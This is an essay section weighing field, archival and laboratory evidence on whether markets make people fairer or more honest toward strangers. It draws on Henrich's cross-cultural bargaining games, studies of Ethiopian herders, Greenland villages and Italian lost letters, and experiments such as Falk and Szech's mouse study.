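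Foraging groups that share a great deal at home can behave very differently from one another in the games. Aché hunters give up their own share of the meat they bring in, and some leave a kill outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Most Aché offered 40 or 50 percent. The Hadza also share meat widely, but they complain about it, and a hunter may wait outside the camp until dark to sneak meat into his shelter. Henrich and colleagues think the Hadza share because they fear gossip and ostracism. An anonymous game removes much of that fear, which may be why the Hadza offered less than the Aché.

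The dictator results also raise a problem for Montesquieu. The rules of the dictator game don't require a player to share, so a person with only a sense of exact justice could keep all the money. Yet people in communities that bought more of their food gave more. Either market life goes with more generosity than Montesquieu saw in Holland, or players think they owe their partner half of a windfall.

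### Trade, or what comes with it

Fifteen populations are a small sample for a claim about markets in general. Across them, the correlation between the share of calories purchased and the average offer in the dictator game is 0.72, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.0, so the real relationship could be moderate or very strong. Some populations also lie far from the trend. The Au of Papua New Guinea bought 1 percent of their calories but made fairly high offers, as they had in the first phase.

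Henrich can reasonably reply that the link between markets and ultimatum offers appeared again in a sample with ten new populations and a better measure. It also held after adjusting for the fact that players in the same place are not independent of one another. The Au were still an exception. Henrich had added a second New Guinea people, the Sursurunga, to see whether the Au were a fluke, and the Sursurunga showed the same pattern. Leaving the Au out raises the correlation to 0.84, but the Sursurunga result is a reason to keep them in. Buying food can't explain why people in these two societies are generous to strangers.

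Repeating the study did not separate the effects of trade from those of the conditions that tend to accompany it. In the first phase, societies that ranked high for market exchange nearly always ranked high for political complexity and frequent dealings with strangers too. The second phase controlled for education and community size but not for courts or police, which Montesquieu thought merchants needed. The share of calories people buy is also an odd measure of commerce. A Missouri nurse who buys all her food counts as fully integrated into the market, even if she has never sold anything. She scores at least as high as a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day, though it was the dealer's honesty that Adam Smith was explaining.

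Causation may also run the other way, because fair-minded groups could find it easier to enter markets. The team wrote in 2005 that it had no way of knowing the direction. In his Evonomics essay, Henrich accepts that the correlation might only mean that "prosocial people are attracted to markets," and answers with later research on Ethiopian herders who lived at different distances from a market. His own theory predicts some influence in both directions. Norms of fairness let a community trade more widely, and wider trade benefits communities that have them. This would partly answer Burke's question about where merchants got the trust they needed to begin, but it also means that commerce can't account for all 17 points.

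Evolutionary psychologists have raised a different objection. The 2010 paper concludes that people in small communities without markets or world religions show "relatively little concern with fairness" toward strangers. Andrew Delton and his colleagues disputed this conclusion in a letter to *Science* later that year. Even the lowest population average in the dictator game was 26 percent of a day's wage, which is a lot to give a stranger for no return. In a 2011 simulation study, Delton's group explained how such generosity could evolve without markets. People can rarely be sure that they will never meet someone again, and they lose less by being generous once to someone who disappears than by losing a partner who would have come back. Evolution could therefore favor some generosity even in encounters that seem unlikely to be repeated.

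Henrich replies that evolutionary explanations of this kind don't account for the differences between populations, or for why those differences track markets. The two accounts can be combined. An evolved disposition may explain why players almost everywhere give something, while local norms explain why the average is 26 percent in one place and 47 percent in another. On that reading, market life adds to a generosity people already have, and a society that lost its markets would not become wholly selfish.

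### What the games measure

People who use money every day may see the games as market transactions, while others see them as something else. The Orma immediately recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local collection for building a school or road, and called it "the harambee game." Wealthy Orma are supposed to give more to a harambee, and they gave more in that game. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee, wealth made no difference. People in Missouri may therefore give more than the Hadza because they already have a rule for the situation, not because they are kinder.

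Henrich would accept much of this. He meant the games to evoke norms for dealing with outsiders, so he was looking for familiar rules. A commercial setting also doesn't automatically make people more generous. Students contributed less to a public goods game when experimenters described it as a joint investment than when they described it as paying for a social event. But the objection limits what the results can prove, because a rule for splitting cash with a stranger may not apply to returning a lost wallet or warning a buyer about a faulty roof.

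*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, September 2026) questions whether the games measure anything in particular. Researchers have used the same gift of money to measure altruism, generosity and sensitivity to norms, often without defining any of them. Some have compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer for use across societies. Jiménez-Buedo replies that scientists developed thermometers and the concept of temperature together, using each to correct the other over a long period. She sees no comparable effort behind the games, and uses the Machiguenga case to argue that they haven't been standardized well enough to compare results across cultures.

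The team's own remarks partly support her. In 2005, the team reported that average behavior in the ultimatum and public goods games was highly correlated across the six societies that played both, and took this as a sign that people carry general values from one situation to another. But Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied to critics in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* that public goods contributions were uncorrelated with ultimatum offers and often reflected other norms. If the two games reflect different norms, neither can be used as a measure of fairness in general.

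Jiménez-Buedo still thinks the games are useful for testing hypotheses, and the hypothesis that market communities give more in them has fairly good support. Her criticism applies mainly to treating the extra 17 points as a measure of virtue.

Anonymous play in a single round is still the nearest available test of character. The experimenter is still present, but Henrich's team also ran versions designed to hide players' choices from the experimenters, and concluded that differences in how far people trusted the anonymity were unlikely to explain the main results. The test is still imperfect because a player who keeps all the money breaks no promise and tells no lie, whereas the shopkeeper who pockets the tourist's change takes money that belongs to the tourist. A person could therefore be stingy in the game but scrupulous in the shop.

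### Villages of one people

If markets teach norms, then within one ethnic group, villages that trade more should be fairer than villages that trade less. Comparing villages within a group holds language, religion and history roughly constant. The anthropologist Michael Gurven made this comparison among the Tsimane, who live along rivers in the Bolivian Amazon. For most of them, the town of San Borja was the only place to buy goods or find paid work, so he used travel time to the town as a measure of market contact. He ran ultimatum and public goods games in five villages at different distances from the town.

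Distance from San Borja made no difference in either game. Nor did speaking Spanish or working for wages, after Gurven allowed for other differences between players. The best predictor was a player's village, which also mattered in a later study of nine villages. Something local affected how people played, but it did not appear to be trade.

The Tsimane results count against the market explanation, though a defender could plausibly reply that the Tsimane were a poor test of it. They bought only 7 percent of their calories on average, so even the villages nearest the town may have traded too little to need rules for dealing with strangers. The Orma, who trade far more, fit the theory better. Their wage earners made higher offers, and Henrich and colleagues report that market integration accounted for much of the difference between Orma communities in the ultimatum game.

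Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, argued that local variation like this is a general problem for cross-cultural studies, because most sample only one community per society and so can't separate the effects of a people's culture from those of the village's circumstances. They compared villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of India, in a public goods game with money and another game with salt, and found that behavior varied between villages. In the salt game, a player's number of adult sisters and the size of the village predicted cooperation, while different factors predicted it in the money game.

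Henrich's team replied forcefully and, in part, convincingly. More than half of its sites in each phase had included at least two communities, and the first phase had covered 58 communities in all. Differences between villages accounted for 4 percent of the variation between players in Lamba and Mace's money game, while differences between societies accounted for 12 percent in the first phase of Henrich's project. In the second phase, differences between sites accounted for 23.5 percent of the variation in ultimatum offers, and differences between communities within a site accounted for only 3 percent. The corresponding figures for the dictator game were 10.5 and 4.5 percent. Ensminger and Henrich's 2014 edited volume on the second phase, *Experimenting with Social Norms*, includes chapters that examine individual sites in more detail.

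By the same figures, about 85 percent of the variation in dictator offers was between people in the same community. Where a person lives and how much of the village's food is bought are therefore weak predictors of how that person will treat a particular stranger.

Local differences can also be as large as those Henrich attributes to markets. In the first phase, Hadza in the biggest camp offered 40 percent in the ultimatum game, while those in the smaller camps offered 27 percent. None of the camps depended on markets, yet this 13-point gap is larger than the 10-point difference associated in the second phase with going from no market integration to full integration. A 2016 study of other hunter-gatherers, *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, found still larger differences when players decided how much rice to keep for themselves. The average player kept 27 percent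 in the most generous of its 18 camps and everything in the least generous, and 43 percent of the variation was between camps. Among the camps where the researchers could measure changes in membership, people in more stable camps kept less. Lasting relationships seem to encourage sharing too, and they don't require buying or selling.

Henrich's theory can accommodate many of these findings because it treats norms as belonging to groups. People learn the local rule from those around them, so a Missouri farmer who sells little and a merchant who sells all day may be equally fair to strangers. Smith suggested something similar when he said that merchants bring probity into fashion once there are enough of them. This changes what the doux commerce thesis can claim about individuals, since on this evidence a trader's honesty toward strangers depends less on how much he has traded than on where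 he learned to trade.

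## Observational studies of people exposed to markets

Fair-minded people may be drawn to markets. To rule this out, researchers look for markets that appeared for reasons unrelated to local honesty. Henrich had pointed to Ethiopian herders who lived at different distances from a market. The fullest study of such herders relies on an emperor's choice of where to put army camps.

### Markets that began as army camps

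The Arsi Oromo herd livestock in Ethiopia's southern highlands. They had no towns or trading centers until Emperor Menelik conquered them in the late nineteenth century and built camps to hold the territory. Markets grew up around the camps to supply his soldiers and their families, and the markets outlasted the camps after his death in 1913. In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Rustagi (2024) argues that Menelik picked high ground for the camps because his riflemen could defend it, not because it had good prospects for trade.

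Rustagi compares members of the same clan who use the same market but live at different distances from it. The 52 groups in his sample are one to five hours' walk away. No roads shorten the trip, and families seldom leave their ancestral land. He paired 720 people for an anonymous public goods game in which each had six birr and the common fund grew by half. A player got back only 0.75 birr for each birr he gave, but if both gave everything, each ended with nine.

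Players also stated how much they would give in response to each amount their partner might give. A selfish player always gives nothing, while a "conditional cooperator" gives more when his partner does. Outside the game, Rustagi looked at how the groups managed their shared forests. Members take turns patrolling the forest, and some groups have written rules that ban grazing for part of the year so that young trees can grow.

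| Measure | Average | Estimated change per extra 1.1 hours' walk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation (0 = ignores partner, 1 = always gives more when partner does) | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Contribution when both choose at once | 2.05 birr | −0.6 |
| Contribution expected from partner | 2.7 birr | −0.65 |
| Time spent patrolling the forest | 28 hours a month | −6 |
| Length of grazing ban | 1.5 months a year | −0.8 |

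If conditional cooperation declines steadily with travel time to market, a group five hours from its market would score about 0.67 lower than a group one hour away, a difference larger than the average score.

Rustagi's explanation depends on what people sell. The main market day is for livestock, and a buyer can't tell by looking whether a cow has a hidden disease or how much milk she gives. No vet checks the animals, and people don't think of going to the police. Far from the markets, herders mostly sell to neighbors whom they also meet at weddings and funerals, and they exclude a known cheat from all of these. Near the markets, herders deal with strangers in a crowd of thousands. When Rustagi told them about a man who had sold a sick cow and asked whether the buyer should find him and get his money back, some of them laughed.

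People near the markets said that trade there depended on *amanuu*, or trust, and that it taught them not to cheat. The share who said trade taught them not to cheat fell by 40 percentage points with each extra 1.1 hours of distance. They could also punish cheats they couldn't find. When two Arsi strangers meet, each first asks which clan the other belongs to, so a buyer who loses his cow can warn people against the seller's whole clan. This is a reputation mechanism in which the clan takes the place of the firm. It can't directly explain choices in an anonymous game, but it may have helped form the habits that players brought to the game.

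Two comparisons support Rustagi's account. Other markets in the area sell metal pots, cloth and rubber boots, which buyers can inspect. People who lived closer to those markets visited them more and were better off, but they were no more cooperative. The livestock markets also hold a second day for such goods. People who came more often on livestock day cooperated more and spent more time on patrol, but coming more often on the second day was not linked to either. Grazing bans were an exception, as they were linked to visits on either day. Overall, the results count against the idea, suggested by Hume's account of towns, that mixing with strangers is enough to improve people, since people also mix with strangers when they trade pots, cloth and boots.

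These comparisons are weaker than the main one. Nobody knows how the other markets came to be where they are, and people who choose to come on livestock day may already differ from those who don't. Rustagi's question about whether markets teach honesty was also leading. The study has a larger limitation as a test of the doux commerce thesis: a player's unnamed partner could easily be someone from his own group, and members patrol the forest to keep outsiders from using it. The study is good evidence that this kind of trade makes people more cooperative, but it does not show how they would treat someone from outside the group.

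### Lying about a die in Greenland

In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) tested more directly how people treat outsiders, with 543 participants in 13 villages in Greenland. In each village, some people take part in the market economy while others live mainly by subsistence, so the researchers could compare neighbors with the same climate, shops and local officials.

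Each player rolled a die in private and reported the number, and higher numbers paid more. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group that reports an average of 4.5 almost certainly contains liars. This game resembles the shopkeeper alone with the tourist more closely than the dictator game does, because a player can take the extra money only by lying. In some versions, a high report also cost another person money, either a fellow villager or an outsider.

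Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) summarizes the study as finding that people exposed to markets were honest, while people in the traditional economy cheated unless a fellow villager would bear the loss. Lund University describes the finding as less discrimination between insiders and outsiders. On the blog's account, people exposed to markets discriminated less because they were more honest with outsiders, not because they had stopped caring about their neighbors.

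People were not assigned to livelihoods at random, which weakens the comparison. Employers may prefer to hire people known for honesty, and people who dislike village obligations may look for paid work. The subsistence villagers may also have thought that taking a little extra from visiting researchers hurt nobody, in which case they could be less strict about the rules of a game without being dishonest in general. Rustagi's design deals better with the lack of random assignment, but the Greenland study is a better test of how people treat outsiders.

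### Letters on Italian sidewalks

People in both studies played games with researchers. Baldassarri (2020), in *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism*, instead scattered 5,980 sealed, stamped and addressed letters across 188 Italian communities and counted how many arrived. A passerby who picked one up did not know that anyone was studying him. Posting it would take a short walk and benefit someone he would never meet.

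Passersby posted 37.8 percent of the letters in the north, 31.5 percent in the center and 18 percent in the south. Baldassarri used five measures of market integration: economic growth between 1871 and 1951, the presence of a cluster of specialized small firms, the share of people in the workforce, women's share of it, and the ratio of private to public jobs. After she controlled for region, all but women's share were still associated with higher return rates, though some of these associations weakened when she added further controls. Two standard measures of social capital, including the density of local associations, did not predict return rates with the same control for region.

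Passersby posted 29.6 percent of letters to people with Italian names and 30.4 percent of those to "Mohamed Hassan," a difference well within chance. They posted only 5.8 percent of letters to members of Parliament. Return rates for the Italian and immigrant names rose together as market integration increased, although Baldassarri could compare the two in only 63 communities. In Greenland, by contrast, market participation was associated with a smaller gap between insiders and outsiders.

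Baldassarri does not claim to have shown cause and effect. Her measures capture prosperity as well as trade, and earlier lost-letter studies within cities found that people in poor neighborhoods returned fewer letters.

*Was Banfield right?* (2021) reports another national experiment, an online study that did not tell players which part of Italy their partners came from. Northerners and southerners were statistically similar in altruism, trust and cooperation, but northerners were more trustworthy. The lost-letter result may still be compatible with this. A lost letter belongs to somebody else, so posting it is as much like returning what an investor has entrusted to you as it is like giving money away.

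### Trade routes, folktales and railroads

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He used a catalog that records which of 2,564 story motifs appear in each society's tales. His market index is the share of 30 concepts, such as trade, money and profit, that appear in a society's motifs. His measure of universalism compares how often the tales mention ideas such as justice, fairness and tolerance with how often they mention family, homeland and obedience.

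A society one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism, 0.41 higher on trust, 0.29 higher on a measure of helping and sharing, and 0.44 higher on mentions of guilt, shame and anger. These links remained when Enke compared only peoples who lived within 100 kilometers of each other.

To get closer to causation, he used two features of geography that encouraged trade, closeness to ancient trade routes and ecological diversity. People whose land includes both forest and grassland, for example, have more to exchange with each other. The part of the market index that these features predict was also associated with morality in nearly every case, and for universalism the estimates rose to between 1.3 and 1.8.

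An estimate that more than triples calls for caution. Crude word counts may have hidden a strong effect, but religion also spread along trade routes. Enke took his distances from a study of how trade spread Islam, and he reports that all four of his moral measures are higher in societies that believe in a moralizing god, so religion could account for some of the effect. He responds that ecological diversity alone gives similar results, so any objection has to apply to both features. The trust result is also fragile, because the estimate fell to 0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from zero when he compared only societies within the same modern country.

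Enke acknowledges that his counts ignore context. A tale about a merchant who betrays a friend's trust counts as a mention of trust. Folklore shows what a society talked about, which may be quite different from how its members behaved when they traded.

Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz studied US counties between 1850 and 1920, when railroads and population growth gave some of them access to much larger markets. Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S* (2025) quotes their finding that better access increased universalism, tolerance and trust in people generally. Migrants to more market-integrated places adapted quickly, especially those exposed to commerce.

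That speed is hard to explain if the norm is purely inherited. In Ethiopia, market distance made about as much difference to the young as to the old, which Rustagi takes as indirect evidence that parents pass these values on. Both findings could hold if newcomers can learn a local norm in a few years and families then pass it on. But migrants choose where to go, and a railroad brings newspapers, schools and sheriffs as well as customers, so the apparent change among migrants may not come from markets alone.

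### Ports where two groups needed each other

The doux commerce thesis also predicts peace, and the political economist Saumitra Jha tested that prediction in South Asia. In the Middle Ages, Muslims had an advantage in shipping across the Indian Ocean. Hindus in the ports could supply goods and services that Muslim merchants needed, and the merchants could carry those goods abroad. Jha found that although the old ports had more mixed populations than other towns, they were only a fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, and still half as prone between 1950 and 1995.

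Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of overseas trade two centuries before the first of those periods, so the original motive for keeping the peace had largely gone. Jha's household evidence suggests that the peace survived through local institutions that people had built to support trade between the two groups.

According to Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Jha argues that trade encourages peace between two groups under three conditions. The groups must supply different things, the stronger group must find it hard to seize or copy what the weaker one supplies, and the weaker group must be able to stop work or leave. A mob can take over a shop more easily than a merchant's contacts in Arabia, and a merchant with ships can move to another port. This is close to Montesquieu's argument about bills of exchange, except that the threat comes from rioters rather than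 the king.

The conditions also explain how commerce can lead to violence. If both groups run the same kind of shop, the stronger one may gain by burning down its competitors' shops. Jha's ports are therefore evidence about the effects of a particular kind of trade. They are weak evidence about character, since people may keep the peace because their institutions reward it. Ports may also differ from other towns in ways that no list of controls captures.

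Evidence from Peru supports the same conclusion. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish forced native populations into new settlements, some of which combined different ethnic groups. Artiles (2024) finds that places do better today if the Spanish brought together diverse groups that had already exchanged crops with each other. She also finds signs that this history left people more open toward other groups. Because the Spanish decided who would live together, these results are less likely to come from tolerant people having sought each other out.

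### Law or exchange

The economist Samuel Bowles gives a different reason why people in market societies might behave well. As Democracy Journal's *Of Markets and Morals* summarizes his view, legislatures, courts and law enforcement do more than tradition to keep liberal societies stable. His *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?* examines the claim, close to Fred Hirsch's view, that markets depend on family, religious and other traditional norms while destroying them. Bowles largely agrees that markets destroy these norms. In a passage quoted by the blog Omniorthogonal (2010), he notes that the United States, perhaps the most market-based of the advanced economies, also employs an unusually large share of its workers in keeping order. But he thinks the claim overrates what tradition contributed.

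Personal security could explain many of the findings about markets. A shopper who can go to court and call the police loses little if a stranger cheats her, so she risks little by trusting people and dealing fairly with them. A herder without such protection might lose half his animals. Countries where people buy most of what they need usually also have working courts, and Henrich's comparison of fifteen societies did not control for courts.

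Rustagi's study is the best answer to Bowles. The herders near markets had no police to turn to in a dispute over a cow, yet they cooperated more than those farther away. The result holds after he controls for distance to local government offices and trust in local government. But clans performed some of the functions of a court, so the study does not show that exchange can sustain good conduct without any enforcement.

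The Greenland study holds the law constant by comparing neighbors, though market participants may still have felt more secure if their incomes were steadier. Baldassarri's communities share one national legal system, which may not protect people equally well everywhere in Italy. Enke tried to measure the influence of institutions directly by counting mentions of law and politics in the folktales. Markets still predicted all four moral measures, while institutions were associated with less universalism. But mentions of kings and judges in folktales are a poor measure of whether people could get a fair hearing. Jha's work can't separate the effect of markets from that of institutions, because institutions are part of his explanation.

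Bowles and Rustagi also imply different outcomes if the Arsi had good courts and vets. On Bowles's view, people who are safer from fraud can be more trusting and more civic. Rustagi's mechanism suggests the reverse, because his herders learned to be trustworthy in a market where nothing else protected the buyer. (He credits the idea partly to earlier work by Bowles, who argued that trade relies on moral commitments when contracts are incomplete.) A test would have to vary the quality of the courts while holding trade constant, and none of these studies does.

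A randomized trial could at least vary trade while holding the courts constant. Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022), in *Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities?*, planned one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A local organization would offer people in rural villages a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in Kananga. If villagers with the taxi became fairer than those without it, their courts and original character could not explain the difference, but other experiences in the city still could.

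### Strangers, gifts and relatives

The studies in Greenland, Italy and the United States all find that people more exposed to markets treat strangers better, and Enke's folktales fit that pattern. There is much less support for the idea that markets make people generous. Returning a lost letter and reporting a die roll honestly do not require giving away one's own money, so an ungenerous person could do both. *Market integration and pro-social behaviour in rural Liberia* reports no robust effect of market integration on gifts in the dictator game, and lower offers in the ultimatum game, whereas Henrich had found that both were higher in more market-integrated communities. The Liberian players seemed to act more strategically, especially when their partner was a trader. Someone who expects a trader to accept any profitable deal has little reason to offer him half.

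The effect on relatives is more troubling. Posch and Raz find that as American counties gained access to markets, cooperation shifted away from kin. Enke writes in a 2025 article for the IMF that societies with looser kinship networks tend to extend fairness to strangers and distant relations alike. His folklore measure can't show whether relatives lose out, because a society scores higher on universalism if its tales mention justice more or family less. In Greenland, honesty toward outsiders did not seem to come at the neighbors' expense, but a dice game involves small sums, while a cousin may need help with a harvest or a debt. A cousin who no longer gets that help may agree with Adam Ferguson that commerce has made people solitary, even if they now treat strangers fairly.

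## Laboratory markets: when trading weakens moral restraint

People who live near a market may differ from people who live far from one in ways that surveys don't record. In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign people to trade or to choose alone, then offer both groups the same temptation. Several such experiments also include a third party who loses when two traders agree on a deal, which the games run by Henrich's team did not.

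### A mouse for ten euros

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known of these experiments in Bonn and published it as *Morals and Markets* (2013). They told participants that a healthy young mouse was in their care. According to the instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), it lived in a small group and could expect to live about two years. Participants also watched a video of mice suffocating in poison gas. The mice in the experiment were real. They were left over from animal research and would normally have died, but the experimenters bought and cared for the ones that participants saved.

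Some participants chose between saving the mouse and taking €10. Others entered a bilateral market, where a seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20. If they agreed, the mouse died; otherwise it lived and neither got any of the €20. A third group traded in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

| Setting | Share willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less |
|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 46% |
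| Sellers in the bilateral market | 72% |
| Sellers in the larger market | 76% |

Sellers in the larger market asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Falk and Szech also ran a version with credit at a local store in place of the mouse, and there it made little difference whether participants traded or chose alone. So bargaining did not simply make participants accept worse terms for everything.

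The press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), extends the researchers' conclusion beyond the laboratory by comparing the participants to people who object to child labor and animal cruelty but still look for the cheapest electronics and food.

### Reasons to care less

Falk and Szech suggested several reasons why a market might have this effect. One is that the buyer and seller share the guilt, so each may feel only half responsible for the mouse, even though either could save it by refusing. Another is that people learn what is acceptable by watching others, so a seller who sees everyone around him trading may conclude that there is nothing very wrong with it. Legal Planet reports a third suggestion from the paper, that bargaining draws attention to the price and away from what happens after the sale.

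Traders in a larger market can also tell themselves that if they refuse, someone else will do it anyway. This was sometimes true in the experiment. If all seven buyers want to trade and eight of the nine sellers are willing, seven mice will die whether or not the ninth seller takes part. But this excuse can't explain most of the result, because the share had already reached 72 percent in the bilateral market, where refusing always saved the mouse.

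The excuse would be stronger in most real markets. Falk and Szech let each seller trade only one mouse at a time. Without that limit, one unscrupulous seller could serve all seven buyers, and the other eight sellers could refuse without saving any mice. Competition would then reward the least scrupulous seller. It works against a dealer who cheats his customers because they can take their business elsewhere, but it doesn't protect the mice, which aren't customers.

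### One round or ten

The participants who chose alone made one decision, while those in the bilateral market played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, point out that either the trading or the repetition could have caused the difference. They ran a new experiment in Zurich to separate the two. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India.

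Participants in the market versions had three minutes to agree with a partner on how to split the 20 francs. In the other versions, one person decided which splits to accept and the partner had no say. All versions therefore involved the same sum of money and the same number of people, unlike Falk and Szech's main comparison. About a hundred people made decisions in each version. The table shows the share who would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less.

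| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, as Falk and Szech in effect did, gives a rise of 33 points, slightly larger than theirs. But nearly all of that rise comes from playing ten rounds. When the number of rounds was held constant, the market and non-market figures differed by half a point in one case and five points in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. A real market effect of ten points could easily go undetected in groups of this size, though probably not one as large as the 26 points in the mouse experiment.

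Part of the rise comes from how the researchers counted. Both teams classified people who played ten rounds by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so someone who protected the patient nine times and took the money once counted as willing. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 percent, both in the market and outside it. That is still well above 41 percent, so repetition made some difference.

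The share of participants willing to take the money stayed about the same from round to round, so they did not become steadily more callous. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 named the same price every time, and they were no less scrupulous than people who decided once. Of the 57 whose price varied, nine in ten would accept 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42 percent would in every round. One possible explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel entitled to behave worse after behaving well. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and they call the analysis inconclusive.

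Falk and Szech's version with store credit doesn't rule out repetition as the cause. People know roughly what store credit is worth to them, so they have little reason to waver, however many times they choose. Falk and Szech could reply that real trading is nearly always repetitive, so markets would still have this effect even if bargaining isn't the cause. But repetition isn't unique to markets, since nurses and tax inspectors also make the same kinds of decisions every day without selling anything.

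Adam Smith thought repetition made merchants honest. But if each of a dealer's twenty contracts a day harms someone who will never be his customer, each one is a chance to let his standards slip, and nobody will punish him for it.

The Zurich participants knew that other people would disapprove. When the researchers asked a separate group of 62 people how most others would judge someone who took 20 francs and canceled the donation, 61 said that most would find it inappropriate. The participants who bargained often treated each other well. About a quarter of those in the one-round market settled on exactly 10 francs, an equal split, and prices below 10 were much rarer than among people who decided alone. They were fair to each other but left the leprosy patient worse off, much as the merchants at Old Calabar could deal fairly with ship captains while harming the captives.

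### Traders who stay away

A market price can also be a poor guide to how scrupulous people are. In an experiment reported in *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016), each completed trade canceled a donation to UNICEF for a potentially life-saving measles vaccine. Participants traded less than in an otherwise similar market where trading harmed nobody, but prices were nearly the same.

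Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers would normally make ten trades at a price of 10. If three people on each side refuse to trade, the remaining seven pairs may still trade at 10. Anyone looking only at the price would conclude that nobody cared about the vaccine, although six of the twenty people gave up a profit to protect it. If only sellers refused, the price would probably rise. In another version of the paper, Sutter and colleagues report that the effect on prices depends on the market's structure.

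The €5 price in the mouse experiment needs the same caution. Nine sellers competed for seven buyers, so those willing to trade had a reason to undercut each other. The price shows that some people would let a mouse die for €5, but it doesn't reflect the sellers who held out for more than €10 or refused to trade at all. Sutter's result is less reassuring for the children who need the vaccine. If refusals reduce the number of trades, they protect some children, but people who don't object can still trade.

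### Paying extra to spare a stranger

In the experiments with mice, surgery and vaccines, the only way to avoid doing harm was to give up the trade, but shoppers can often buy a less harmful product instead. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao studied this choice in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). In their laboratory market, sellers could make a product cheaply at a third party's expense or pay more to make it harmlessly. Buyers then chose among the offers.

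Many Swiss participants preferred the harmless product throughout the experiment, and buyers paid a higher price for it. This generally held when the researchers added competition among sellers or gave buyers less information. Responsible sellers could stay in the market despite competition because enough buyers were willing to cover their extra costs.

The researchers then compared participants in Switzerland and China. The two groups showed about the same concern for other people in choices outside a market, but inside the market the harmful product was considerably more common in China. Although two groups of participants can't represent two countries, the difference is hard to explain if markets weaken everyone's morals in the same way. It fits better with the idea that people learn different rules for what a buyer or seller owes a bystander, as they may learn different rules for sharing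 money with a stranger.

Buyers in both countries still showed less concern for the third party than people who made a comparable choice on their own. Bartling has worked on one experiment in which a market reduced concern for others and another in which it made no clear difference. His later paper with Fehr and Özdemir cites the earlier one as a reason not to conclude that markets never erode morals. The kind of market may explain the different results. A buyer comparing several sellers' prices might think less about a third party than someone bargaining with one partner over whether to cancel a surgery.

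### Forty-five experiments at once

If small changes in design lead to different answers, no single experiment can settle the question. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design their own experiments. Ninety-five teams submitted a design. The organizers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. Each design had one version with competition and one without, and paid participants real money for their choices. The organizers recruited 18,123 people online and assigned them to the designs at random, about 400 to each. They fixed their analysis in advance and pooled the results of all 45 designs, so no team could leave out a disappointing result.

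On average, competition made people behave slightly worse. The effect was −0.085 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person facing competition would behave less morally about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. On a rough conversion to the same unit, the mouse experiment's rise from 46 to 72 percent is about 0.6, or seven times as large.

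The effect of competition varied widely across designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. In the main analysis, eight of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence of harm, two gave at least suggestive evidence of improvement, and 35 were inconclusive.

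The teams also rated the quality of each other's designs. When the higher-rated and lower-rated halves were analyzed separately, only the lower-rated half showed clear harm from competition. But the ratings did not predict effect sizes across all 45 designs, so this split is only weak evidence that the average effect comes from poor experiments.

These results bear only partly on the doux commerce thesis, because the teams could define competition as they liked. People can compete for a prize without buying or selling anything, or trade without a rival. The study still makes it unlikely that competition causes severe moral damage in most settings. It also shows why one researcher could run a good experiment and honestly report that markets corrupt people, while another reports the opposite.

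### Reading about trade

One small experiment found that reminding people of markets made them more trusting. Al-Ubaydli, Houser and colleagues (2013), in *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust*, gave students at George Mason University 15 sets of five jumbled words and asked them to make a sentence from four of the words in each set. For half of the students, 12 of the sets contained a word connected with markets or trade. The students then played a trust game in which the sender could send an anonymous partner up to $6 of her $8.

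Senders who had read the market words sent $3.40 on average, compared with $2.40 for the others. The researchers then ran a version in which the partner could not return anything, so only generosity could motivate a gift. Both groups sent $2.30. The market words therefore seem to have made senders expect more from strangers without making the senders more generous.

The partners did not meet this expectation. Those who had read the market words returned slightly more than those who hadn't, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A sender who trusted such a partner with $6 got back $5.50 on average, and one who sent $4 got back $3.20. The experimenters tripled the money sent, so trust still created wealth, but the partners kept all of the gain and a little of the original money. The experiment did not find that commerce makes people trustworthy, which eighteenth-century writers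 had claimed.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' explanation, like Samuel Bowles's, relies partly on the law. People who trade with strangers usually have good experiences, in part because the law punishes anyone who breaks a contract. They may forget about the law, conclude that strangers are trustworthy, and carry this belief into a game where no law protects them.

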